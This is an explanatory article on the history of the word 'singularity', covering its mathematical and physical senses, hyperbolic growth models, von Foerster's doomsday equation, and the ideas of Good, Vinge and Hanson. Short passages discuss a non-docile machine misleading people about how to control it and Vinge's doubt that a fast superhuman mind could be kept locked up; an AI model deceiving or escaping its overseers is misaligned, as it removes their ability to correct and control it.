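# The word "singularity" in debates about artificial intelligence: its history, its meanings and its use today

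## What the word means in mathematics and physics

In 2026 the heads of several technology companies said that the singularity had begun. Critics replied that none of them had defined the word.

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "the singularity" usually means a runaway change in human affairs, driven by machines more intelligent than people. Accounts differ on how fast the change would be, whether it has a date, and whether anyone could foresee what comes after. Mathematicians and physicists, who used the word first, apply it to places where a formula or theory stops giving sensible answers. Writers on technology borrowed the word along with three of its associations, which have separate origins: infinity, a point of no return, and a region nobody can see into.

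### Points where a function breaks down

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops being well behaved in some other way. The usual example is 1/x. The function equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without bound as x shrinks further toward 0. At x = 0 it has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

A singularity can occur where a function's value is finite. The absolute value of x (the number with any minus sign dropped) is zero at x = 0, but its graph has a sharp corner there and therefore no slope. Some singularities come only from the way people describe a thing. When a traveller walks straight over the North Pole, their longitude jumps by 180 degrees, though nothing unusual happens on the ground, and a different coordinate system removes the jump. A singularity in a formula therefore does not by itself show that the thing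 described does anything unusual at that point.

Complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers (numbers that fill a plane instead of a line), has a stricter term, the "essential singularity". The function 1/z grows towards infinity as z approaches zero from any direction, and mathematicians call such a point a pole. At an essential singularity, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point*, the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. The online reference MathWorld gives e^(1/z) at zero as an example. This function is about 22,026 at z = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at z = −0.1. If z approaches zero along the imaginary axis, the value moves around a circle of radius 1 and never settles. Picard's theorem states that in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most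 one exception.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) quotes a 1958 obituary in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In the strict mathematical sense, those words would describe a future that tends towards no definite state. A curve that rises to infinity at a given date has a pole, which is a much milder kind of singularity. But Ulam's passage contains no function, so the mathematical sense can apply only as a metaphor.

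### Black holes: the singularity and the horizon

Physics supplied a second set of images, from black holes. A black hole is a region of spacetime from which nothing can escape, and its boundary is called the event horizon. NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy* explains that the speed needed to escape from inside the horizon exceeds the speed of light, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts a singularity at the black hole's centre, a point where matter is crushed to infinite density. Astronomers do not know whether such a point physically exists, and NASA acknowledges that the prediction may only mark the limits of the theory.

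Physicists have not agreed on an exact definition of a singularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in spacetime itself. The most widely accepted test it gives is that some possible path through spacetime stops after a finite time and cannot continue. A traveller on that path would "run out of world". Calling the singularity a place is awkward, because there are no locations without a well-behaved geometry. A singularity also does not logically require an event horizon. Roger Penrose's 1965 singularity theorem concerns light paths that end, and does not involve event horizons.

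The horizon limits what outsiders can know, and the singularity is where the theory breaks down. Writers on AI often confuse the two. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes the singularity as a threshold past which people cannot predict how the technology will advance, which is a description of a horizon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets the physics of the horizon right but uses it to describe entering the singularity. In remarks reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared this to gliding over an event horizon, after which the traveller can never return, though everything seems the same as before. In a real black hole, the singularity would still lie ahead of that traveller. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter notes in *What's Inside a Black Hole?* that it would be invisible because it lies in the traveller's future.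 Even within the metaphor, then, saying that we have passed the point of no return is different from saying that we have reached the singularity.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Most arguments about a technological singularity are about growth. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. A quantity that doubles every 20 years grows fourfold in 40 years and 32-fold in a century. It eventually becomes enormous, but its value is finite on every date.

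Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on. The intervals never add up to more than 40 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 40. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date at which its formula reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity.

| Year | Doubling every 20 years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
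| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 35 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 37.5 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 38.75 | 3.83 | 32 |
| 40 | 4 | no value |

The hyperbolic quantity is the smaller of the two for the first 20 years. It reaches a thousand times its starting size about two weeks before the end of year 40, and a million times about twenty minutes before. An observer with noisy data from the first two decades could easily mistake one curve for the other.

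The difference comes from a single exponent. For exponential growth the equation is

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x(t) = x₀e^(kt).

Here x₀ is the starting size and k a constant. Each unit of x adds new units at the same rate whatever the total, and the doubling time is always ln 2/k. For hyperbolic growth the equation is

dx/dt = kx², with the solution x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t).

Now each unit adds new units at a rate proportional to the total, so the growth rate per unit rises as the total grows. Going from x to 2x takes a time of 1/(2kx), which halves with every doubling. The denominator of the solution reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), which is the date of the singularity. In the table x₀ is 1 and k is 1/40, so the singularity comes in year 40. Any exponent above 1 also produces a singularity, though the date changes.

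Hyperbolic formulas sometimes fit real data well. *Doomsday* (1960), by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two students, Mora and Amiot, fitted a growth law to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that the best-fitting exponent was close to 2, the hyperbolic case. The reasoning behind the law was that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can grow faster per head than a smaller one. The formula reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Time (1960) made clear that von Foerster did not really expect this.

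No population could have followed the curve to its end. The yearly growth rate on such a curve is one divided by the number of years remaining. In 1960, with 66 years to go, the formula gave a rate of about 1.5 percent, which was realistic. With ten years to go, it gave 10 percent. With one year to go, the population would have had to double within six months, which the length of a human pregnancy makes impossible. The formula leaves out the limits on every real growth process, which has some step that takes a minimum time or some input that runs short.

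Actual growth was less dramatic. Willms found the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the start of the shortfall at about 1993 and links it partly to falling birth rates. The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by the geophysicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette. The population therefore kept up with the curve for more than twenty years after the formula's mechanism had stopped working. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

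Johansen and Sornette fitted population and economic output again and got a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. This is a quarter of a century later than the date calculated in 1960, which suggests that no single date of this kind is very reliable. They expect friction and the finite size of the system to round off the peak before it reaches infinity. They interpret the singularity in the formula as a sign of an abrupt change to another regime, but the formula cannot be used to predict what that regime will be. An idealised ball that loses the same fraction of its energy at each bounce also changes regime abruptly, because it makes infinitely many bounces in a finite time and then lies still.

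A defender of hyperbolic growth can answer that limits can rise. In the logistic equation, the standard model of limited growth, growth slows as the population nears a ceiling called the carrying capacity. But *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* points out that if the ceiling rises faster than the population, the finite-time singularity returns. Whether technology can raise ceilings that quickly, and for how long, is an empirical question.

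### The terms from artificial intelligence

Four terms recur throughout the debate about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and some are much less demanding than others. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly all such tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion", a term the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1965, is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that this process would cause.

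Recursive self-improvement is the usual reason for expecting the squared equation to apply to machines. Kendiukhov (2020) derives the equation from this idea in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. In the model, while people do the engineering, AI improves at a rate proportional to its own level, A, and to the engineers' intelligence, which is constant, so A grows exponentially. Once A matches the human level, AI takes over as engineer, A replaces the constant, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA². As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor speed, assumes that it doubles every 18 months, and sets human intelligence at 100 times the machines' starting level. Machines then reach the human level after about ten years, and A becomes infinite in the formula a little over two years later.

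Those figures depend on the assumption that progress is directly proportional to the engineer's intelligence. Kendiukhov shows that if progress rises with the logarithm of intelligence instead, AI grows faster than any exponential but still has a finite value on every date. According to Kendiukhov, this pattern, which has no singularity, is the one that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who brought the word to a wide public, supports with his data. The paper acknowledges that physical limits would also keep A finite, but defends the model on the grounds that a vertical line on the graph can mark the date of a change in regime.

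Walsh doubts that the loop would run away. Being better at a task is different from being better at improving oneself, and Walsh judged in 2016 that most AI systems had shown diminishing returns. Much has changed since then, but if each generation of a system improves by half as much as the one before, the system can improve itself for ever and never get beyond twice its original intelligence.

Walsh also objects that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. He adds that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale, since an exponential curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hyperbolic growth in a quantity x also becomes a straight line if one plots −1/x instead. This hardly matters for a population, because people come in whole numbers and everyone counts them the same way. But intelligence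 has no agreed unit, so a forecast that it will become infinite depends partly on the scale chosen.

Writers usually treat AGI and the singularity as different events. AGI is a level of ability, and a singularity might follow once machines at that level begin to improve themselves. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, describes AGI as a milestone that could come first, and cites Kurzweil's dates of about 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and about 2045 for the merging of human and machine intelligence. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the 2026 announcements, also takes the singularity to mean a step beyond AGI. One can also expect superhuman machines without expecting a singularity. Walsh predicted in 2016 that AI would surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but thought that human engineers might have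 to program much of it themselves, "painfully".

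## First statements of the idea, 1958 to 1965

The word "singularity" and the idea of self-improving machines first appeared in print separately. Ulam used the word in 1958 while writing about technology in general, and Good described the machines in 1965 using a different term. Between those years, von Foerster and his students calculated a date on which the human population would become infinite.

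Parts of the idea are older. Mahendra Prasad, writing in *AI Magazine*, argues that the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, was the first to propose an intelligence explosion and to model it mathematically. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) credits Condorcet with "a singularity in the human intellectual faculties", which reads a twentieth-century term into a book from 1795. The American historian Henry Adams came closer to the later argument. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology from the rate at which coal output doubled. By 1909 he had extended the law to thought, and he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A fixed doubling time for coal output could not produce that date, because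 exponential growth never reaches infinity.

### Ulam's report of a conversation

In 1958 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published a memorial issue for John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the early computers and who had died in February 1957. In a long tribute, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching some essential singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The bookseller who runs the blog JF Ptak Science Books reproduces the sentence there, having found it through a 1993 paper by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.

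Ulam was summarising, so nobody can now tell which of the two men chose the word. Later accounts are often more certain. Lara and colleagues say that von Neumann coined the term in 1957. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a think tank called the Sapience Project, writes that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of the singularity. Ulam's wording is much weaker than a forecast. He describes how things appear, gives no date, and allows that human affairs might continue in a form that people of his time would not recognise.

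Ulam's sentence mentions technology and ways of life but not intelligent machines, although von Neumann had lectured on self-reproducing machines in 1949 and could easily have raised the subject. Fisher and Severini leave out the words about ways of life when they quote the passage, which makes it look more like a claim about technology alone. "Can We Survive Technology?", an essay von Neumann published in *Fortune* in 1955, may be a better guide to what he had in mind. It deals with nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate, and his main worry is that the Earth is becoming too small for the forces people can release. Eden holds that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden treats Ulam's sentence as the canonical definition, although it has only the first two.

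Writers also disagree about where the image came from. Eden traces it to black holes and rejects a mathematical origin, while Fisher and Severini write that the term came from both mathematics and physics. For the 1958 use, mathematics is the more likely source. "Essential singularity" is a standard term in complex analysis, von Neumann and Ulam were both mathematicians, and Ulam was writing for other mathematicians. The phrase "could not continue" may also come from complex analysis, where mathematicians routinely ask whether a function can be continued past a given point. Physicists did not start using the name "black hole" until the 1960s, and Penrose published his singularity theorem in 1965.

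Eden prefers the black hole mainly because its horizon represents our inability to foresee what follows. That fits some later writers well, but Ulam wrote about whether human affairs could continue and made no claim about whether anyone could predict them.

### Von Foerster's population equation

The word appeared again two years later, in its strict mathematical sense. Heinz von Foerster, of the University of Illinois, was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. On 4 November 1960 he, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. The paper refers to an "interesting singularity" due in about 2027.

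They began with the logistic model, which fruit flies in milk bottles follow roughly. For people, who can cooperate, von Foerster and colleagues replaced it with a growth rate that rises with numbers. If N is the population, the growth law is

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), with the solution N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

Here a₀, k and K are constants and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors' best fit was

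N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

With k at 0.99, the exponent in the growth law is 2.01. The formula typically missed the historical estimates by 7 percent. For 2000, the gap to 2026.87 is 26.87 years. Raising 26.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 26, and dividing 179 billion by 26 gives 6.9 billion.

| Year | Years left on the formula | Population on the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
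| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | a little over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 27 billion | a little under 8 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 0.87 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion |

One day before the end, the formula gives a population of about 60 trillion, which leaves roughly two square metres of land per person. This explains the paper's most famous line, that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death".

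The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years, which gave a range from 2021 to 2032. In another joke, von Foerster and his co-authors ran the formula backwards to find when "Adam" lived, as the only person in the population. They put him about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

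Demographers criticized the forecast. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*. Dorn's own prediction did badly. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, notes that the equation beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby, whose website lists the replies to the paper, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

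In 1963 a witness for the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the paper supported the use of pesticides, because farmers would have so many people to feed. According to The Week, the paper also appeared in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971, as proof that the government had no compelling reason to favour a larger population.

The fit failed because the authors had misread the cause of the growth. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because parents were having more of them. Once fewer children died, families chose to have fewer children, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Falling death rates can speed up growth only while there are still many early deaths to prevent. Cohen puts the peak of the growth rate in the early 1960s,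 some years before the date Johansen and Sornette give. Both dates are within about ten years of publication.

In the interview with Gibbs, Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation does leave this out, but the last page of the paper is almost entirely about lowering the birth rate. Von Foerster and his students proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and calculated that keeping the population steady would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, but the population is still growing, partly because people live longer and the large generations born earlier are still having children.

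It is doubtful that von Foerster meant the paper as a prediction. Its subtitle gives the date only on condition that population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. He says it was meant to show that models which assume the future will follow the same rules as the past are hopeless, and to urge people to limit population before natural constraints did. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, is less certain. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, never publicly said the paper was a joke, and never wrote about population again. His archive shows that the doomsday victims were originally going to "choke", and that he once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter before learning that the letter was a joke.

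If Rocha is right, von Foerster used infinity to show that the trend must break, because it leads to something impossible. Many later writers on the singularity started from similar curves but took the vertical part as a sign of what was coming. The essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", released as a recording by the SSC Podcast (2019), ties von Foerster's equation directly to their idea.

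When the date arrived in November 2026, most coverage treated it as a curiosity about population. Several reports, including GeekWeek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), noted that governments now worry about low birth rates. The BBC asked the mathematician Sarah Hart whether the world was ending. In *News just in*, Hart (2026) added that for once AI was not to blame.

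Some of the reports also got the mathematics wrong. UA.News and Origo both wrote that von Foerster had assumed exponential growth, which could never have given him a doomsday. Exponential growth from the formula's 1960 population, at its 1960 rate, would have produced about 7.5 billion people by November 2026, not far from the real 8.3 billion. Some of that closeness is luck, since actual growth was faster than this at first and slower later. But the comparison shows that almost all of the formula's error came from assuming that the growth rate itself would keep rising.

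### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought machines into the story. His 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to what writers now call superintelligence. The central argument takes only a few lines. With its steps written out, it runs:

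1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

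The argument is strong as far as the third step. The first step is true by definition, and few people would deny the second. There is also a good case for the third, that the machine could improve on itself. If people could design it, a much better designer with the same knowledge and tools should be able to design something better, unless the first machine was already close to the best possible.

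The fourth step, that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, needs further support, because Good's premises don't specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If the gains kept shrinking, as in Walsh's objection, there might be no explosion. Progress could also be slow because someone or something has to build and test each design, and even a clever designer may have to wait months for a factory. Philosophers later wrote more formal versions of the argument to deal with such gaps.

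The condition about docility applies only to the fifth step. On Good's reasoning, the explosion would happen whether or not the machine was docile, but people could safely leave the inventing to it only if it was. The condition is odd because Good has people learning from the machine itself how to control it, so they would have to trust its answer before they had any means of control. A machine that was not docile could give them bad advice. Good did not claim that an intelligent machine would automatically be docile, and by making docility a condition he allowed that it might not be.

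Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. The best-known success of those years came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, not just chess. The missed date suggests that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't weaken his argument about what would happen once one existed.

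Good called the event an "intelligence explosion". An explosion is violent and fast, but it stops when the fuel runs out. Unlike a singularity, it involves no infinite quantity, and people outside can watch it happen. Later accounts often merge the two ideas, as Eden does in writing that Good expected the singularity to take the form of an intelligence explosion. That is a fair description of how the ideas fit together today, but Good did not use the word "singularity" for them. Vinge later tied the word to machines more intelligent than people.

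## Vernor Vinge ties the word to superhuman intelligence, 1982 to 1993

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He is the first writer known to have used "singularity" for the arrival of minds more intelligent than people. He also claimed that people living before the event cannot know what comes after it, and readers have often treated the two claims as one.

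### The word gets into print

In a 2001 interview with *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge remembered first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The panel was probably at that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, since he later recalled an audience member's remark there about the idea. He argued on the panel that a machine as intelligent as a person would soon make things very different, and that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

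In a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, Vinge wrote that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole. The comparison confuses a black hole's singularity with its event horizon. Vinge also wrote that novelists who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

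In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoids the problem in another way. Its characters travel into the far future inside force fields that stop time, and come out to find the Earth empty. Everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century, after a period of ever faster progress, and none of the survivors saw it happen. They argue about whether humanity turned into something greater or was destroyed, and Vinge never settles the question.

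Vinge's *Omni* piece, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, uses "singularity" without "technological". The dictionary's oldest quotation for "technological singularity" comes from a 1997 book by Damien Broderick, but Vinge's 1993 paper has the phrase in its title and text, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a version of the paper that winter. In this sense, "singularity" dates from January 1983 and "technological singularity" from 1993 at the latest. Someone may still find an earlier example of the full phrase, perhaps in 1980s fiction.

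The meaning had begun to change before the paper came out. In a 1989 story in *Analog*, Marc Stiegler explained Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. He credited the idea to "Vernor and Vinge" but left out the superhuman minds.

### The argument of the 1993 paper

Vinge wrote "The Coming Technological Singularity" for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. A copy circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). The paper opens by forecasting that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended".

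Vinge defined the singularity as the change that comes when technology creates entities with greater than human intelligence. He thought the name fit because "our old models must be discarded" at that point. This use is close to the mathematical sense of the word, but it does not require anything to become infinite. In 1998 Vinge conceded that the word's greatest weakness was its suggestion that something would become infinite.

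Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might wake up together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence that superhuman intelligence would arrive. But having several routes makes success more likely only if one can fail without the others failing too, and by his own account three of the four depend largely on better computer hardware.

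Vinge thought that improving people, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed letting mixed teams of people and computers into chess tournaments. He also discussed brain implants, and said that one carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. He had hoped this approach would also be safer but came to doubt it. One of his reviewers warned of a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, while a mind built from scratch might not treat it that way.

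The paper quotes Ulam's sentence about von Neumann, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would have a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In the *Locus* interview he said that he and von Neumann agreed about the effect, a situation nobody could know in advance, but differed about the cause. He thought Good had understood the runaway growth in intelligence but had not followed up its most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

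Vinge expected the change to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a variation by letting animals live or die, which takes generations. People can imagine the result of an action and drop a bad idea without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Machines that did this at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. They would also design still more intelligent machines, each in less time than the last. Developments that people had thought a million years away would probably come within a century.

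The analogy works well for problems that a simulation can settle, such as a game of chess. It is weaker for a new drug, because a simulation of the body is only as good as the measurements behind it, and the pace of living cells limits how fast people can take those measurements. The paper is also vague about the kind of growth involved. Vinge calls it "an exponential runaway", but steadily shrinking intervals are typical of hyperbolic growth, and he gives no equation to show which he means.

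Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind resembles a human one but runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would have more than 2,700 years to think during each day of its keepers' time, and Vinge doubted that they could keep it locked up. A "strongly superhuman" mind would be faster and also think better. He suspected that a dog's mind could run at high speed for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. He did not expect built-in rules to keep people safe, since rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build machines without them. He thought that competition would also keep governments from preventing the singularity, however much they feared it.

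### The dates and the warning signs

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge died in March 2024, and the period from 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended. The thirty years in the paper's opening forecast ended in March 2023, but that forecast covers only the "technological means" of creating superhuman intelligence, and it is hard to say when people have the means to do something they have not yet done.

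The range is based mainly on estimates of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, computers would close the smaller gap in 15 years, by about 2007, and the larger one in 50 years, by about 2042.

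Vinge's range is nearly the same as Moravec's, but by his own reasoning it should have been later. Moravec's estimate covers only hardware, and Vinge expected the software to need so many false starts that machines would become self-aware only after the hardware was much more powerful than the brain.

He also described signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, until there was true technological unemployment and only a small elite did productive work. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He thought the delay had fallen from decades in the 1960s to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. The idea of the singularity would become familiar, but the event would still come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off while "tweaking some parameters".

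These signs are weak evidence because most of them could appear even if superhuman intelligence never emerged. Good ordinary software can replace skilled workers, and the Internet alone could make ideas spread faster. The idea of a singularity is familiar today partly because Vinge wrote about it.

The paper also describes what would happen if the singularity never came, either because the brain is far more powerful than most estimates or because machines cannot have minds. In that case, Vinge expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, as people found that they could not automate the design work needed for further progress. There would be powerful computers and superb digital sound and pictures, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably call it a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Processor clock speeds did level off in about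 2005, mainly because of heat, but manufacturers kept adding computing power by running many processors side by side.

### Hanson's critical discussion

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea examined properly, because he thought conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody stayed on one topic long enough to test it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. I. J. Good was invited but was not among the thirteen. An open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

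In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim is much milder than his statement in *Omni* that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". He later returned to a stronger version in an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, calling the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable".

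Bostrom asked whether the word "singularity" would still apply if only some of what Vinge described came true. If superhuman minds appeared and progress became extremely fast, but people could predict the results, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would not talk past one another.

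Vinge's conclusion that superhuman minds would make the future unknowable depends on a further premise, that a mind cannot foresee what a much more intelligent mind will do. He supported this premise by comparing people with animals. A goldfish has no idea what people are doing, and he expected people to understand just as little about their successors.

Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly. People can think abstractly and know a good deal about minds in general, so he thought they should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind, even if it took them a long time. The programmer Hal Finney argued, in the posts collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), that even insects predict people to some extent. A butterfly does not understand why anyone would want to catch it, but its habit of avoiding large animals often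 saves it. Lice and fleas have thrived on people without knowing anything about them.

It is also possible to predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A weak chess player cannot foresee a champion's moves but can be fairly sure who will win, because both players know the aim of the game. Bostrom made a similar point about superhuman minds. People will build the first ones and may be able to influence their values, and anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal about the world such minds would make. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that physical law rules out some futures regardless of anyone's intelligence. As far as anyone knows, even a superhuman mind could not send a signal faster than light.

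The premise is strongest when applied to details, because anyone who could describe exactly what a superhuman engineer will invent would already have invented it. But this is also true of human engineers, since nobody in 1900 could have described the transistor. Greater intelligence makes the future harder to predict, perhaps much harder, but it doesn't make every forecast impossible. Not knowing a system's aims may matter more, and that would be a problem even if the machine were no smarter than its builders.

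Vinge made a stronger argument than the goldfish comparison. If minds could copy themselves, merge, or grow and shrink to suit a task, words such as "self" and "death" might no longer apply to them, and forecasts that used those words would fail. This is a good reason to distrust detailed pictures of life after the singularity. But Vinge's own advice would make little sense if nobody could predict anything. In 1993 he compared the singularity to an avalanche and hoped that the people who triggered it could choose better starting conditions. As Bostrom pointed out, people have no reason to try to steer an event unless they can anticipate some of its consequences.

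In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and questioned his timing instead. Most thoughtful people, Hanson wrote, would agree that our descendants in a billion years might be beyond our imagination, but Vinge thought this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took the argument to be that progress speeds up when processors do. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. He added that the huge gains in computer speed during the twentieth century had made little difference to the rate of progress.

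Finney answered that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to have much effect. Once they did thousands of times more of it than people, he said, the world's ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even if Finney was right, the result might be a doubling every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Hanson thought the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI. In his argument, computers as capable as people take over the design of computers and need two years to double their speed. Every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, but the computers think twice as fast after each one, so each takes half as long as the last. The result is a finite-time singularity after four years.

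Hanson objected that if the amount of thinking determined how fast computers improved, they should have improved faster as the human population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 with no such effect. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario. The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that even a superintelligence could change everything overnight, because it would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower organisations.

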